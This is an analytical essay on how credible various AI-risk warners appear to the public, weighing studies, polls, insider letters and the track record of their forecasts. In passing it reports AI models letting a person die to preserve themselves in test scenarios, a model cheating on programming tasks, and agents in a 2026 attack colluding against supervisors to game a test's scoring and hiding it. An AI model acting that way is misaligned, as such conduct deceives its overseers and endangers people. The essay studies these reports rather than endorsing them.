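Of those who saw the first video, 54 percent also said that Lynas had changed his mind. Because so many of them took him for a convert, comparing them with viewers of the other videos would understate any credibility he gained by converting. Participants also gave their opinions of GM crops before they rated the arguments, and one rating item, whether an argument "helped me feel confident about GM crops", came close to measuring that opinion again. People who already liked the crops, or had just come to like them, would naturally rate the arguments as strong. The total effect on opinions was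 small. Adding up the published coefficients gives about 0.08 for the second video and 0.13 for the third, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.75.

Older studies cited by Lyons and colleagues found the opposite. In 1973 Dutton reported that people trusted speakers who had broken with their own organisation more than those who repeated its position. In 1975 Levine and Valle found that audiences rated a reformed alcoholic more favourably than a lifelong teetotaller as a speaker against alcohol. The second study is more relevant because its comparison resembles the one between Hinton and Russell.

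Lynas also moved from fearing a technology to supporting it, when most scientists already did. Hinton moved the other way, and his field remains divided. Lyons and colleagues say that conversions in the opposite direction to Lynas's might work differently.

Researchers and campaigners have mostly tested what to say about AI rather than who should say it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book at Harvard in March 2026. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continued unimpeded rose from 50 to 70 percent. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. Newcomers evidently didn't need a book by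 a Nobel laureate to become more worried, but the attendees were already unusually worried, and there was no second event with a different speaker for comparison.

### Why a salary matters

An audience may accept that someone understands AI and still doubt that he is telling the truth. On 30 May 2023 more than 350 people, including Hinton and Altman, signed the published one-sentence statement on extinction. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute told PopSci in *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*, "Don't be fooled: it's self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm." The writer Douglas Rushkoff compared the executives to a man who shouts "hold me back!" because he doesn't want to fight.

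The charge is that warning of extinction makes a product seem powerful enough to be worth investing in, and distracts regulators from the harm it already does. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety organised the statement, answered that it would be reckless to ignore either present or future harms. He also called the statement a "coming out" for people in the industry who had kept their fears private. His first answer addresses the complaint about distraction but not the executives' motives, and outsiders can't check what a company's staff fear in private.

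A warner's financial interests are easier to check. If 60 percent of executives who believe in the danger would warn of it publicly, and 30 percent of those who don't would do the same to make their product sound powerful, an executive's warning has a likelihood ratio of 2. It should raise a listener's confidence that he is sincere from 30 percent to 46 percent. If 10 percent of employees who believe in the danger would give up their jobs and shares to warn of it, but only 1 percent of those who don't would, the ratio is 10, and the same listener's confidence should rise from 30 percent to 81 percent. These figures are invented, but the direction is hard to dispute, because employees have little reason to quit just to promote their employer.

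An employee who gives up a career to warn about AI answers only the charge of insincerity. People also give up careers for false beliefs, so the listener learns much more about what the employee thinks than about whether AI will kill anyone.

Hinton was old enough to retire and gave up less than Coxon, who lost his Anthropic shares by leaving. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* reports that Kokotajlo refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from criticising OpenAI. Coxon also answered the marketing charge, writing that many executives tone down their fears in public "to sound sensible" and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. If he is right, companies understate the danger their leaders see.

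Bengio and Russell had no salary from an AI company to give up. Bengio's role at LawZero does open him to suspicion of a different conflict of interest. Yudkowsky's institute depends on donors who share its fears, and a sceptic can reasonably say that it would lose income if he said the danger had passed. But none of the three profits when an AI company sells more.

Independence can explain why an audience might listen to any of the four before it listens to Altman. It can't explain why the four fared so differently, because all of them have been outside the companies since May 2023. Yudkowsky was independent for two decades before most politicians had heard of him.

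The only evidence on this from audiences is weak. In the summer of 2026, the polling firm Engagious tested messages about AI on focus groups of conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial as they listened. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first script relied on warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, in August, the firm replaced the three names with the story of the attack on Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified.

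Engagious had also changed other parts of the script, and it didn't assign people to the two versions at random. It never tried an independent scientist. Still, the groups suggest that describing something that has already happened can persuade people who aren't moved by a famous name, and any warner can do that.

### Pacing the Frontier

Employees know things outsiders don't, because they see models and safety tests before the public does. In June 2024, current and former staff from OpenAI and Google published a letter asking for whistleblower protections. They called themselves "among the few people who can hold [the companies] accountable", according to The Drum's *AI researchers with ties to OpenAI and Google speak up* (2024). But Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned that readers hoping for shocking revelations would be disappointed. Kokotajlo's one specific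 complaint in the accompanying newspaper article was that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The group also said that OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, which may be why they revealed so little.

Far more insiders spoke out two years later. The letter "Pacing the Frontier", published in late July 2026, had 1,224 signatories from the leading AI companies within about a day. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces its text in his post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter says that companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and warns that progress could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow frontier AI. They did not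 ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not mention extinction.

The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Andrew Trask compared the number of signatories from three companies with each company's employee count on LinkedIn on 28 July.

| Company | Share who signed | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
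| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

Mowshowitz goes too far when he reads the letter as proof that many employees are "terrified". He also praises its wording for letting people sign whether or not they think it is time to slow down, and a person can want the ability to slow down without expecting a disaster. The low percentages of employees who signed also don't show that the others disagreed. Many of them may work in sales or law, and Mowshowitz thinks a much higher share of the best-known researchers signed.

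The letter strengthens the independents' case where it had been weakest. Sceptics could say that Hinton, Bengio and Russell did not work on the newest systems and were out of touch with what those systems could do, but that is hard to say about Pachocki. The letter also made it easier for politicians to repeat part of the warning, because they could attribute it to the industry.

But most of these people risked very little by signing. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and an Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with his chief executive. By the reasoning about salaries, such a signature is weaker evidence of sincerity than a resignation. The letter is also open to the charge of marketing, since a company that claims to be close to automating AI research is also describing a very valuable product. Listeners who suspect the companies of marketing need to hear from someone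 who knows the subject and doesn't work for them, so the letter gave them more reason to want the independents' opinion.

In the press, insiders partly replaced the independents, most obviously when Coxon resigned that September. Politicians used both. Sanders quoted Hubinger alongside Hinton and Bengio, and Costa still chose Hinton for the Dublin summit, although many of the letter's signatories knew the newest models better than Hinton did.

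## Do specific predictions earn or cost credibility?

An outsider who has never seen a company's newest model can still show that he understands AI by predicting what that model will do. The table lists the best-known checkable predictions by the warners and by two people often compared with them. It omits Bengio because he mostly gives wide ranges of years, none of which has ended yet.

| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Result by late 2026 | Reaction |
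|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Transformative nanotechnology "no later than 2010" | 2010 | Did not happen | Critics revived it in 2022 |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | His team's AI would "reach transhumanity", "probably around 2008 or 2010" | 2020 at the latest | Did not happen | Critics revived it in 2022 |
| Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning would do better than radiologists "within five years", or perhaps ten | 2021 or 2026 | Good at narrow tasks, but has not replaced radiologists | Critics still quote it, and Hinton has corrected it |
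| Yudkowsky, 2017 | Even odds that AI would end the world | 2030 | Open | Readers took it as half a joke |
| Kokotajlo, August 2021 | A year-by-year account of AI's progress | 2026 | Good on the technology, poor on propaganda | It became his main credential |
| Yudkowsky, November 2021 | At least a 16% chance of an AI able to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | End of 2025 | Happened in July 2025 | His opponent conceded |
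| Christiano, November 2021 | At most an 8% chance of the same, and 4% for the hardest problem | 2025 contest | Gold, but the hardest problem went unsolved | He had promised Yudkowsky a little credit |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | AI programmers better than any human in March 2027 | March 2027 | Open, with progress slower than forecast | Wide readership, then mockery |
| Russell, mid-2020s | 75% that breakthroughs will come too late to stop the AI bubble bursting | None | Open | Too early to judge |

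Only the bet on 2030 is directly about catastrophe. The other predictions are about how fast AI would improve or what it would do to an industry, so even if they all proved correct, the warners' main claim would remain untested.

### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten.

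Hospitals hired more radiologists. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400, 55 percent more than in 2016. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in radiology that year, according to the magazine Works in Progress. AI became good at spotting particular abnormalities in scans, and many hospitals use it for that. But radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, compare the results with the patient's history and advise other doctors.

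Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This was a real correction, but it was generous to himself, because his advice to stop training radiologists applied to the whole profession. If American hospitals had followed it, they would have run short of newly qualified radiologists in the early 2020s.

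The mistake is relevant to Hinton's warnings about catastrophe because he went too quickly from what a machine could do to what would happen in the world, and critics suspect the pioneers of doing the same when they talk about extinction. But Hinton has also underestimated AI. Two years later he told Ford that machines would probably need more than a decade to hold a convincing conversation, which was far too slow. Because he has made large errors in both directions, a listener should widen his ranges of dates without moving them earlier or later.

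Geoffrey Hinton's mistaken 2016 prediction that AI would outperform radiologists within five years seems to have hurt his credibility little. The deadline passed in 2021, so every reporter who called him in May 2023 could have asked about it first. They still asked him for interviews, and he won a Nobel Prize the next year. The people who bring up the prediction are mostly people who already disagree with him.

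### Yudkowsky's early forecasts

Critics have examined Yudkowsky's failed predictions much more thoroughly. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, collected several of them in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022). He wrote it after Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" essay had frightened people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good. Garfinkel thought many newcomers were adopting Yudkowsky's near certainty because it was his, and he advised them to give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other intelligent person who had thought about the subject for a long time.

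Garfinkel's clearest examples are the oldest. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he expected machines that could build things atom by atom to arrive by 2010. He was virtually certain that someone would misuse them, and he wanted to create a superintelligence first because he thought nothing else could prevent extinction. Garfinkel believes this was a large part of why the institute that became MIRI was founded. In 2001, Yudkowsky apparently thought its small team would probably build a machine more capable than people within the decade.

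Garfinkel's next example is Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement using some deep insight to write an AI clever enough to rewrite itself. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data. The huge data centres of 2026 fit Hanson's view much better on this point, though Hanson had also praised a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which now looks like a dead end. Garfinkel's remaining examples are more disputable, because they depend on whether Yudkowsky's later arguments were as weak as Garfinkel thinks.

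He called his examples cherry-picked and expected a fuller survey to make Yudkowsky look better. This is a serious limitation, because a listener needs to know how often a source is right as well as how often he is wrong, and the list covers only misses.

Yudkowsky had disowned his early work long before. His website tells readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. The 2001 forecast was also presented as "only a guess" that depended on funding. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), he joked about a "teenaged futurist" who had predicted war with nanotechnology before 2015. He credited the futurist with being plainly wrong and noticing it, rather than giving a range of dates too wide to refute.

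Several readers thought it unfair to bring up opinions from Yudkowsky's youth. Garfinkel replied that few students decide that a new technology is about to kill everyone, start an organisation to prevent it and spend years on it. Yudkowsky's old belief also closely resembles his present one. Garfinkel conceded that he hadn't properly justified his post's advice about how far to trust Yudkowsky, and said he might drop one of the examples.

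The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to the whole method. He wrote that most people with clean records have never made a large claim, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who works on a new subject. He thought trusting someone is mainly useful for learning which ideas deserve attention, and that Yudkowsky had been early and right about that. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but he would correct for this and keep listening. A reader making that correction might treat Yudkowsky's 90 percent as 45 percent.

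The safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that the exact number can matter enormously, for example to a donor deciding whether to fund work against pandemics that could kill everyone. If AI has a 99.99 percent chance of killing everyone, that work matters in only one future in 10,000, compared with more than half of futures if the chance is below 50 percent. Shah had the 99.99 percent figure only secondhand, but his point holds for any probability very close to 100 percent.

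Shah and Ngo are talking about different uses of a track record. Someone who wants to know whether AI might escape human control can read Yudkowsky's argument and check its steps. His 1999 views on nanotechnology don't affect whether those steps are sound. But a reader who can't check them has to decide how much to trust Yudkowsky when he says he is nearly sure. His early errors matter to that decision because he was nearly sure then too, though they deserve less weight than recent errors would, since people learn between the ages of 20 and 45.

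In his comment, Garfinkel also makes an argument that favours Hinton and Bengio. A pioneer may have been early because he had more foresight or because he is easily convinced, and he is attached to his own theory. Someone who first dismissed the idea and later accepted it has at least shown that evidence can change his mind.

### The Olympiad

Yudkowsky has rarely named a year since. In the same 2021 essay he called doing so "a cognitively harmful sort of activity", because he trusted his intuitions more than any figure he might attach to them. The best-known exception is his bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI will end the world by 2030. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, he gave Caplan 50-50 odds, "albeit not totally seriously". Because nobody could collect after the end of the world, Caplan paid him $100 upfront. If Yudkowsky loses, he will owe Caplan $200, adjusted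 for inflation.

His dispute with Paul Christiano was a better test. In November 2021 they were arguing about how suddenly AI would improve, and they looked for a question they disagreed on that would be answered soon. Most of their disagreements would have taken decades to settle, such as whether the world economy would double over a four-year period before the world ended. They found a smaller disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the best school mathematicians from each country attempt six very hard problems and about 8 percent win gold.

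In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put the chance of an AI winning IMO gold by 2025 at under 8 percent and said Yudkowsky's estimate was over 16 percent. Christiano gave only a 4 percent chance to an AI solving the hardest problem. He offered Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit", meaning one doubling of the odds, if an AI won gold. Yudkowsky had thought a win twice as likely (16/8), so someone who had trusted the two men's forecasts equally should afterwards trust Yudkowsky's twice as much. If no AI won, the ratio in Christiano's favour would be only 92/84, or about 1.1, which is roughly an eighth of a bit.

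Yudkowsky therefore stood to gain much more than he could lose, though he was much less likely to win. He would have gained more with a bolder forecast. At 50 percent, he would have gained more than two and a half bits from a gold medal and lost almost one from a failure. Christiano publicly invited him to name a higher figure and then wrote to him, but Yudkowsky kept his forecast at 16 percent.

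In July 2025 experimental models from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, the threshold for gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced Google's result in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. The Olympiad's graders marked the Google model's work, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its model's proofs. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), forecasters asked in July 2021 gave a median date of 2043 for a gold medal, and even in 2025 prediction markets implied that gold was unlikely that year.

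Both models failed the sixth and hardest problem, so Christiano's more confident prediction was correct. He had written in advance that gold without solving the hardest problem would change his mind less. The play-money betting market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* on Manifold resolved to yes that December, and Christiano confirmed the result.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) gives a reason not to read too much into the result. The five problems the models solved happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was far harder than anything a machine had managed. With one more hard problem, neither company could have announced a gold medal. Christiano had foreseen this kind of luck in 2022, noting that an AI would get several attempts and that one of the contests might happen to suit it.

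A single bit is about the right amount of credit for Yudkowsky. He was less wrong than Christiano about something that surprised nearly everyone, but he too apparently thought it probably wouldn't happen. Christiano also warned that he was testing only his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Neither man had spent long on the question, and the outcome is not evidence about what goals a superintelligence would have.

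### Kokotajlo's dates

Daniel Kokotajlo has made far more checkable claims than any of the four warners. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he posted "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year forecast of AI's progress. He correctly predicted training runs that cost $100 million or more, sweeping American controls on the export of AI chips, and models that reason through a problem in written steps before answering. He also expected AI to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta already had a system among the top tenth of players in an online league by 2022. His worst guesses were about politics. Much of the essay predicts that AI propaganda and censorship would split the internet into hostile zones, which has not happened on anything like the scale he described.

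Kokotajlo's essay is better evidence about him than the Olympiad result is about Yudkowsky, because he made dozens of predictions on one subject and a single lucky guess can't explain a good score across all of them. Few people outside the AI safety community read the essay when it came out. It added to his credibility in April 2025, when he and four co-authors published the scenario "AI 2027", which introduced him as someone whose earlier predictions had held up well.

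AI 2027 describes AI systems that become better than the best human programmers in March 2027, speed up AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, the AI systems then kill everyone. Vice President JD Vance said he had read it. The scenario gave readers more to argue about than any earlier warning that merely called AI dangerous, and its dates were a large part of the appeal.

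The dates also made AI 2027 easy to misread. Despite the title, Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028, and some of his co-authors expected things to take longer. When progress seemed to slow after GPT-5, he answered that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 from the start and were now a little longer still. He had begun to say "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". His answer was accurate, but it would sound like an excuse to anyone who had read only the title.

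The AI 2027 team later judged that AI had progressed at about 65 percent of the pace in its scenario, then revised this to "more like 75%". If AI had kept to one of those paces from April 2025 onwards, the superhuman programmers due in March 2027 would arrive around March 2028 at 65 percent, or in the autumn of 2027 at 75 percent. This is good forecasting, given that most researchers in 2023 did not expect machines to surpass people at every task until the 2040s. But the team chose what to measure and how to average it, and its early milestones were the easiest to get right because they were closest to what companies had already announced.

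Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, told MIT Technology Review in December 2025 that forecasts of AGI by 2027 were setting up a "boy-who-cried-wolf moment". She expected people to dismiss even those who had called 2027 only a possibility, which she thought would be unfair, and to stop listening to others who worried about AI but had never given a short timeline.

Some of this had already happened when she spoke. White House officials had treated the disappointment with GPT-5 as a refutation of all the warners. A missed date should count mainly against the people who were confident of it, but audiences can make that distinction only if they remember who said what, and newspapers have already attributed Christiano's three-year forecast to Hinton.

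Russell has put a 75 percent chance on breakthroughs coming too late to save the AI industry from a bursting bubble. This is consistent with his warnings about superintelligence, because his argument never depended on dates. If the bubble does burst, many people will probably take it as proof that warners like him were wrong, and he would have the best reason to complain, because he predicted it. He gave no deadline, so it is hard to prove him wrong. The fall in AI shares after the midterm elections doesn't prove him right either, since investors were reacting to the prospect of regulation, not to a lack of breakthroughs.

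Kokotajlo's standing recovered quickly from the slump. By March 2026 he was briefing Bernie Sanders, and Joe Rogan interviewed him after that summer's break-ins. But Toner's fear is about the end of 2027, so nobody can test it before then.

### Can anything prove the warnings wrong?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make nearly the opposite complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a commercial interest in the answer because they run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, and they begin by saying that their critics accuse them of destroying the world. They argue that the theory in Yudkowsky and Soares's book predicts nothing about today's AI systems, so no observation could count against it.

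Barnett and colleagues point out that Yudkowsky and Soares's chapter on why AI will want the wrong things contains an 800-word conversation between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented company, but almost no research. The online supplement does list real cases: several models chose to let a person die to save themselves in a test scenario, one model regularly cheated on programming tasks, and another praised Hitler. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is just what one would expect if AI had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all human behaviour, which a system could easily have picked up from human writing.

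Barnett and colleagues' strongest objection is to how Yudkowsky and Soares treat good behaviour. Millions of people use chatbots every day and find them helpful, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that this is poor evidence about a model's motives because companies train models to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a co-worker who brings in biscuits of planning to poison the office. If bad behaviour is more likely when the theory is true, good behaviour must be less likely, so anyone who counts the blackmail as evidence for the theory has to count the helpful conversations as evidence against it, at least slightly. Yudkowsky himself taught this rule in his early essays, calling it conservation of expected evidence.

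Barnett and colleagues also dispute the comparison with evolution. Evolution can change a brain only through the genes, which hold very little of what the brain later learns, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly. They therefore think training is more like a child's upbringing than natural selection, and people raised to believe that lending at interest is wrong generally do believe it.

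One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum answered that a chain of reasoning can be good evidence before anyone has run an experiment. If a person can work out how a machine might deceive its trainers, a more capable machine might work it out too, even though today's models can't. Critics also tend to dismiss laboratory demonstrations as artificial. Another reader thought it hardly mattered whether a machine's drives were alien. A human who suddenly became superintelligent would also be dangerous, because he would want things that other people don't.

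The answer about capable machines means that today's friendly chatbots don't count against the theory. But if both sides expect weak systems to behave well, the chatbots' good behaviour isn't evidence for either side, and Yudkowsky and Soares have to rest their certainty on reasoning alone.

Barnett and colleagues have a similar difficulty. They believe companies can make AI safe by releasing one version after another and fixing what goes wrong, because there will be a long period in which AI is strong enough to cause trouble but too weak to take over. They cite the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as evidence. Nobody can check in advance whether this will still work on a system that could defeat everyone.

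The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came eight months after Barnett and colleagues published their essay. They had written that people rarely if ever catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and this remained true, since the agents were trying to find out how a test was scored. The essay had also named this kind of cheating as one of the more plausible risks. But hundreds of agents had conspired against their supervisors and tried to hide it, which is harder to dismiss as a quirk that the next version will fix. The two theories now differ on something observable. If Barnett and colleagues are right, companies should be able to train such behaviour out of stronger models and keep it out, whereas if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it should keep returning in forms that are harder to detect.

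Critics can't easily say that the same Yudkowsky claims are both unfalsifiable and already proven wrong. His early forecasts did turn out to be wrong. He then mostly stopped naming years, so he had fewer failures but also fewer chances to show that his judgement had improved.

### Whether hits paid as well as misses cost

Audiences did not give hits and misses equal weight, but they did not punish every miss either. Hinton was badly and publicly wrong about radiologists and still became the most sought-after warner in the world. Yudkowsky's errors from around the age of 20 were still being disputed two decades later. His success over the Olympiad earned him one bit of credit from Christiano, and politicians and reviewers did not cite it as a reason for listening to him. The mathematics can't explain this difference. Hinton's miss should have counted for more than a guess about nanotechnology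 by someone of about 20, because it was more recent and he was 68 and talking about his own invention.

Reputation better explains why Yudkowsky's bad forecast counted against him more than Hinton's did. Reporters sought out Hinton because he helped create modern AI, and one bad forecast didn't change that. Yudkowsky has no degree or prize, so people deciding how far to trust him had little but his record to judge by. Garfinkel's readers were also specialists who care about forecasting, whereas newspaper editors would probably have thought the nanotechnology forecast too obscure to print.

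Kokotajlo shows that a warner without Hinton's fame can benefit from making specific predictions, but he needed a long list of them, four years for them to come true, and a second publication to remind people of the first. It is clearer that his correct predictions brought readers to "AI 2027" than that they made people believe him. Vance read the scenario, but a few months later two administration officials said that events had proved people like its authors wrong.

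## How much do tone and the remedy demanded explain?

People put off by Yudkowsky often blame his tone, by which they may mean how sure he sounds, how frightening his language is, or how drastic a remedy he demands. The four warners differ on all three.

| Warner | How sure he sounds | How frightening his language is | What he wants done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | "without much confidence" (May 2023, on when machines will surpass people) | Humanity could be "toast" (November 2026) | Global regulation (November 2026) |
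| Bengio | "I really don't know" (February 2026, on whether anyone will solve control in time) | Just saying "We're doomed" won't help (May 2023) | An international agreement (February 2026) |
| Russell | His case "isn't about imminence" (December 2025) | The danger is not "spooky emergent consciousness" (in surveys since 2016) | A regulator and a kill switch (July 2023) |
| Yudkowsky | "Everyone Dies" (September 2025, if anyone builds it) | "Everyone on Earth could fall over dead in the same second" (2023) | "Shut it All Down" (March 2023) |

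Yudkowsky is at the extreme in every column, so we can't tell from his reception alone which of the three mattered. Hinton's case is more informative, because he frightens people while admitting that he isn't sure. On the remedy, he is closer to Yudkowsky than the table suggests, since he signed the petition against superintelligence.

### Sounding certain

Sounding sure helps a speaker whose claims nobody can check. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) asked 184 people, mostly students, to guess strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. Each participant got advice from an invented adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. Some advisers claimed to be about 95 percent sure and others only about 30 percent. For the first five photographs, an adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time.

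Advisers who had been sure and wrong scored lowest for credibility, at 2.23 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.84 for those who had been hesitant and wrong. Among advisers who had been right, the sure ones scored 4.00 and the hesitant ones 3.67.

In a second experiment, with 377 people, some participants never learned whether the adviser was right. They rated confident advisers above hesitant ones, 3.54 against 3.20, and moved their own guesses 93 percent of the way towards a confident adviser's answer, compared with 60 percent for a hesitant one. Confidence also put people off checking. Other participants could give up a lottery ticket to find out how accurate the adviser had been, but only 35 percent of those with a confident adviser ever did so, compared with 53 percent of those with a hesitant one.

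Certainty may have helped Yudkowsky less with the general public than these results suggest. They imply a benefit because nobody can yet check whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, but the participants believed that the adviser had seen more than they had, and no second adviser contradicted him. Yudkowsky's readers have no such assurance about him, and they can compare him with Hinton, who fears the same thing and says that nobody knows. Specialists know Yudkowsky's old forecasts, so they are more like the participants who learned the answers. His certainty therefore probably damaged his credibility most with people like Garfinkel and Christiano.

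### Frightening people

Editors have good reason to print frightening claims. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, by a critic of the warners, cites a Guardian journalist who said in 2023 that his piece on AI's worst cases drew five times as many readers as the one on its best cases. The headline on the worst-case piece was Yudkowsky's remark about everyone falling over dead. He had said only that this "could" happen, so the headline attracted readers because it was vivid, without claiming certainty.

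It is less clear whether fear changes what people do. Health researchers have argued about this for decades, according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*. Opponents think frightening messages make people defensive, while supporters think they improve attitudes and behaviour. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative* cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) that found positive effects on health behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the 54 measured whether people then got vaccinated, and it found that fear made no difference.

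According to a widely used theory, described in *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, frightened people tend to act on a danger if they believe a remedy will work. If they see no workable remedy, they tend to manage their fear instead by avoiding or rejecting the message. On this theory, Russell should do well, because he proposes a way to build safe machines, and Hinton should do badly, because he told an audience in May 2023 that he wasn't sure there was a solution. The press preferred Hinton, but the theory is about how frightened people respond, and reporters can use a striking quotation whether or not it offers a remedy.

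*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, by Johanna, describes an Oxford master's project that tested the effect of fear in messages about AI. The project randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. One group read a frightening article about AI risk, one read a hopeful article about efforts to reduce it, one read a mixture, and the last was a control group. The frightening article raised estimates of the risk most. Nine percent of its readers called the risk of extinction extremely high, compared with 2 percent of the control group. Its readers were also the most supportive of a six-month pause in AI development. All three articles increased support for a federal regulator, with no significant difference between them.

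Yet readers found the frightening article less credible. A warning can apparently make people more worried about AI and more doubtful of what they have just read. If they hold that doubt against the writer, the warning helps his cause but damages his reputation. The evidence for this is thin. The dissertation is unpublished, it used only one article for each tone, and Johanna warns that it tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

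### Asking for something drastic

Many scientists worry that they will seem less trustworthy if they advocate a policy. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested this on more than 1,200 American adults. One of the team wrote in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* that each person read a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and a single Facebook post by him. Of the six versions of the post, only the one supporting nuclear energy harmed his credibility, according to ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists*.

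A Dutch experiment found that a mild request can even increase credibility. In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) showed 996 people a text by an invented professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. In one version he only gave the facts. In the other he also told readers to remove their tiles and mentioned that he had removed his own. Readers of the second version rated him slightly more credible, mainly because he seemed more sensitive. But people less concerned about climate change reacted less well to it, and it did not make more readers feel that they should do something about their gardens.

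A request about garden tiles is much less extreme than the airstrikes in Yudkowsky's TIME article. Climate scientists also have the support of most of their field, which the AI warners lack. So these experiments can't show how much credibility Yudkowsky lost through his proposal. They do suggest that asking for a policy is fairly safe for a scientist's credibility unless the policy is divisive. If that holds for AI, Russell would have lost little credibility by asking for a kill switch, while Yudkowsky would have lost much more by asking for a worldwide shutdown.

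van Sebille and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people trusted scientists less when they expected information and got persuasion, unless the scientists were open about their motives. Bengio follows this advice closely when he tells interviewers whether he is speaking as the chair of the International AI Safety Report or for himself. Hinton is less careful. In other experiments Americans found scientists less credible the more openly they took a political side, and he called Trump's attempt to prevent AI regulation "crazy" on television.

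### Tests with real warnings about AI

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to make the public aware of existential risks, came close to comparing three of the four warners directly. In April 2023 it surveyed 350 American adults before and after they read or watched one of seven news items, including Yudkowsky's TIME article. Each item was shown to 50 people.

| News item | People more aware of AI as an extinction threat | Rise in average estimate of the likelihood | Rise in concern (0 to 10) | People who trusted the outlet |
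|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's article in TIME | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 | Over 80% |
| Russell on CNN | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 | Over 80% |
| Fox News article on Hinton | About 30% | About 4 points | 0.9 | 55% |

Yudkowsky's article did about as well as Russell's interview and better than the article on Hinton, whose headline quoted him as saying only that AI wiping out humanity was "not inconceivable". If a harsh tone or a drastic remedy put ordinary readers off, Yudkowsky's article should have done worst.

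The comparison has serious weaknesses. Each warner appeared in a different outlet, and one item was a video. The survey company's participants also lean left. A reader commenting on *Paper summary*, a post about the Observatory's first study, points out that 74 percent of them had voted for Joe Biden, which may be why the Fox News items did poorly. With 50 people per item, a gap between 48 and 30 percent could also be due to chance. And the Observatory asked people about AI, not about the warners, so Yudkowsky's readers may have become more worried about AI while thinking he was a crank.

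The Harvard survey of March 2026 has a similar limitation. Nate Soares, not Yudkowsky, gave the talk, which lasted about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, raised objections in an on-stage conversation of about 35 minutes and later wrote up the results with Soares. They compared answers from 89 people, about half of those in the room. They had no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may want to agree with him.

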